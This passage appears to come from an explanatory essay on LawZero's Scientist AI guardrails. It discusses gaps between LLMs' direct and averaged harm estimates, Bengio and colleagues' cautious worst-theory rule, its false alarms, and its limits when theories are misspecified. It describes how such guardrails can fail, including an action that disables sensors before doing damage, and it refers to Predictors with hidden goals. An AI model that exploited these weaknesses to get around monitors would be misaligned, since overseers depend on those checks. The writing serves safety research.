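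| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 44% |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over fewer items, so a few large gaps can push it above the average gap.)

On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the models' own averages. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's depended mostly on the wording, so averaging its answers across several wordings would reduce it, while much of Gemini's would remain. The persistent gaps also differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference.

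The gaps were close to zero on simple items that stated every number. They were largest on claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words, where Haiku's gaps averaged 0.80.

A large gap between the two answers is a useful warning that the direct answer may be wrong. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1, depending on the model. Part of this increase is expected, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

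In one case the averaged answer was exactly right and the direct answer was wrong. The question was what share of batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. An older production line had made 54% of the batteries, and a newer line had made the rest. Among slowly charged batteries, 79% from the older line kept their capacity, compared with 39% from the newer line. DeepSeek gave these numbers correctly, and their weighted average is 60.5%. But its direct answer was 67.35%, the rate among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line.

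This case was not typical. For every model, the averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer at most half the time. On items with gaps above 0.5, the average was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Breaking a question into readable parts helps if the model judges the parts well, but otherwise adds new errors.

The averages in the table come from only 90 items, and the models ran at different reasoning settings. None had Scientist AI's training, so the test doesn't show whether that training would close the gaps. The test is more relevant to LawZero's short-term plan to adapt existing language models into guardrails that explain their estimates. If such a guardrail acted on its direct answer, a user who read its explanation would sometimes see reasons for a different number.

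### Acting on the worst plausible theory

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the new disinfectant, because the average is 0.091. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious rule. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. If that person is in the minority, a vote may approve a harmful action. A committee that always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate can't underestimate the harm. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the rule must also account for the weights, and the paper gives two versions.

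One version finds the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and compares that theory's probability of harm with the threshold. In the table, this is the lead theory. Its probability of harm is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the disinfectant.

The rule never underestimates the harm once the true theory has the largest weight. Any other theory then has at most the same weight, so its product can be larger only if it predicts more harm. If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, that theory eventually gains the largest weight, but the paper doesn't say how many observations this takes. Before then, the rule can fail. Suppose two theories have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and give harm probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4. The products are 0.045 and 0.040, so the guardrail uses 0.05 and allows the action, even if the second theory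 is true.

The other version doesn't need independent observations:

1. Put the theories in order of weight, starting with the heaviest.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own weight.
3. Act on the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives.

The lead theory has 0.2 of the total weight, so it stays on the list if α is 0.2 or less. The guardrail then blocks the disinfectant. If α is 0.3, only the two heavier theories remain, and the guardrail allows the disinfectant with an estimated harm of 0.02.

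How small α must be depends on the true theory's weight, which is its prior multiplied by P_true(data)/P_mix(data). By the argument behind the no-hypercompression inequality, P_mix(data) reaches 1/δ times P_true(data) with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight stays above δ times its prior, and Bengio and colleagues show that this holds at all times simultaneously. If α is smaller than δ times the prior, then with the same probability the true theory is always on the list, and the highest estimate on the list is at least the true probability of harm. For a true theory with a prior of 1/3 and a guarantee of 95%, α must be below about 0.017.

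When the rule blocks an action, a single theory can explain why. Here, a theory with a weight of 0.2 gives a 40% chance of harm because the disinfectant may dissolve lead from old pipes. A reader can compare the 40% with the threshold and see that a test on old pipes would provide the relevant evidence. A single theory can't explain an approval, which requires that no plausible theory give a probability of harm above 0.1. The same asymmetry makes votes among readable classifiers hard to explain. The guardrail also has to search for the worst theory every time, and Bengio and colleagues list an efficient search as an open problem.

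Lowering the threshold on the average would not have the same effect as using the cautious rule. If all three theories gave a harm probability of 0.091, the average would be unchanged, but the cautious rule would allow the action. A threshold of 0.09 would block it in both cases. Someone who trusts the weights and cares only about expected harm has no reason to treat the two cases differently. The cautious rule is for people who want protection whichever theory is true.

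The cautious rule is especially useful when data can't distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether sensors will record harm. As long as the sensors work, both fit the data equally well, so their relative weights never change. Their predictions differ for an action that disables the sensors and then does damage. If the theory of actual harm has a weight of 0.05 and gives a probability of 0.9, while the other gives zero, the average is 0.045, and a threshold of 0.1 allows the action. The cautious rule blocks it if α is 0.05 or less.

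### False alarms

If the weights in the disinfectant example are right, there is an 80% chance that the true probability of harm is 0.02 or less and the block is a false alarm. A false alarm may also be hard to correct. Suppose the town could try the disinfectant in one district at a time, and each theory's probability of harm applied separately to each trial. Six harmless trials would reduce the lead theory's weight enough for the first version of the rule to allow the disinfectant. But the rule also blocks the trials, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a laboratory.

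Bengio and colleagues measured this drawback in a simple game. A player chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a theory. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety.

Over 10,000 games, the version with α close to zero rejected almost every option, which led to few explosions but also little reward, even at looser thresholds. With α close to 1, the rule rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. The version based on products was about as restrictive as the one with a small α, although the game violated its assumption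 of independent observations.

The average allowed no explosions at strict thresholds and many at looser ones. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 choices that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. The threshold for a single action therefore has to account for how many actions will follow.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, a range where the rule rejects almost everything. A larger set of theories makes this worse. If the true theory takes 500 bits to write down, its prior is about 2^(−500), and α must be smaller still. Another theory could match the ordinary one except that it predicts the next action will cause a disaster. It fits all past data and may need only 30 more bits, which gives it about a billionth of the ordinary theory's weight. This hardly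 changes the average but is far above α, so the cautious rule would block the action. One could write such a theory for almost any action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior.

The 2026 design goes back to a single probability from the Predictor. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

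### When no theory in the set is true

The guarantees for the cautious rule assume that the true theory is in the set and has a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post on an online forum, objects that they provide no assurance if this assumption fails. Checking the assumption would require verifying that some theory in the set describes the world accurately enough to predict harm. According to the post, this amounts to the safety problem that the guarantees were supposed to solve.

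One reply, from Bengio and colleagues in 2024, is that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the weight still moves to the theories closest to the truth, meaning those with the lowest expected log loss. This helps somewhat, but a theory can predict ordinary observations best and still be wrong about a rare disaster. The warning signs of misspecification from the regression experiment are similarly limited, because they can only reveal a poor fit to data already observed.

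In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied that their set contains every theory anyone could write in words, mathematics or computer code of any length, so it should include every known scientific model. This makes it much more plausible that the set contains the true theory, and it follows Ryabko's advice to enlarge the set until it certainly contains the true process. But the true theory may then have an extremely small prior, and the cautious rule keeps its guarantee only by blocking almost everything. Their 2026 guardrail avoids these false alarms by using the averaged probability, but loses the protection when the true theory has a small weight.

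Another objection is that observation alone often can't show which of two things causes the other, so a system that never acts may never find the right causal theory. A mixture can represent this ignorance by giving weight to both directions. To reduce the ignorance, Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between the leading theories, and that people carry them out. A list of theories would help a reader understand why an experiment is worth doing, even when it doesn't explain the current average.

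The forum post also argues that no theorem about training can stop someone from building an agent around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues agree that their guarantees don't rule this out. Their main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor with hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. If the averaged probability of harm is too low because the data or the theories are inadequate, a Predictor that reproduces it perfectly will still allow the action.
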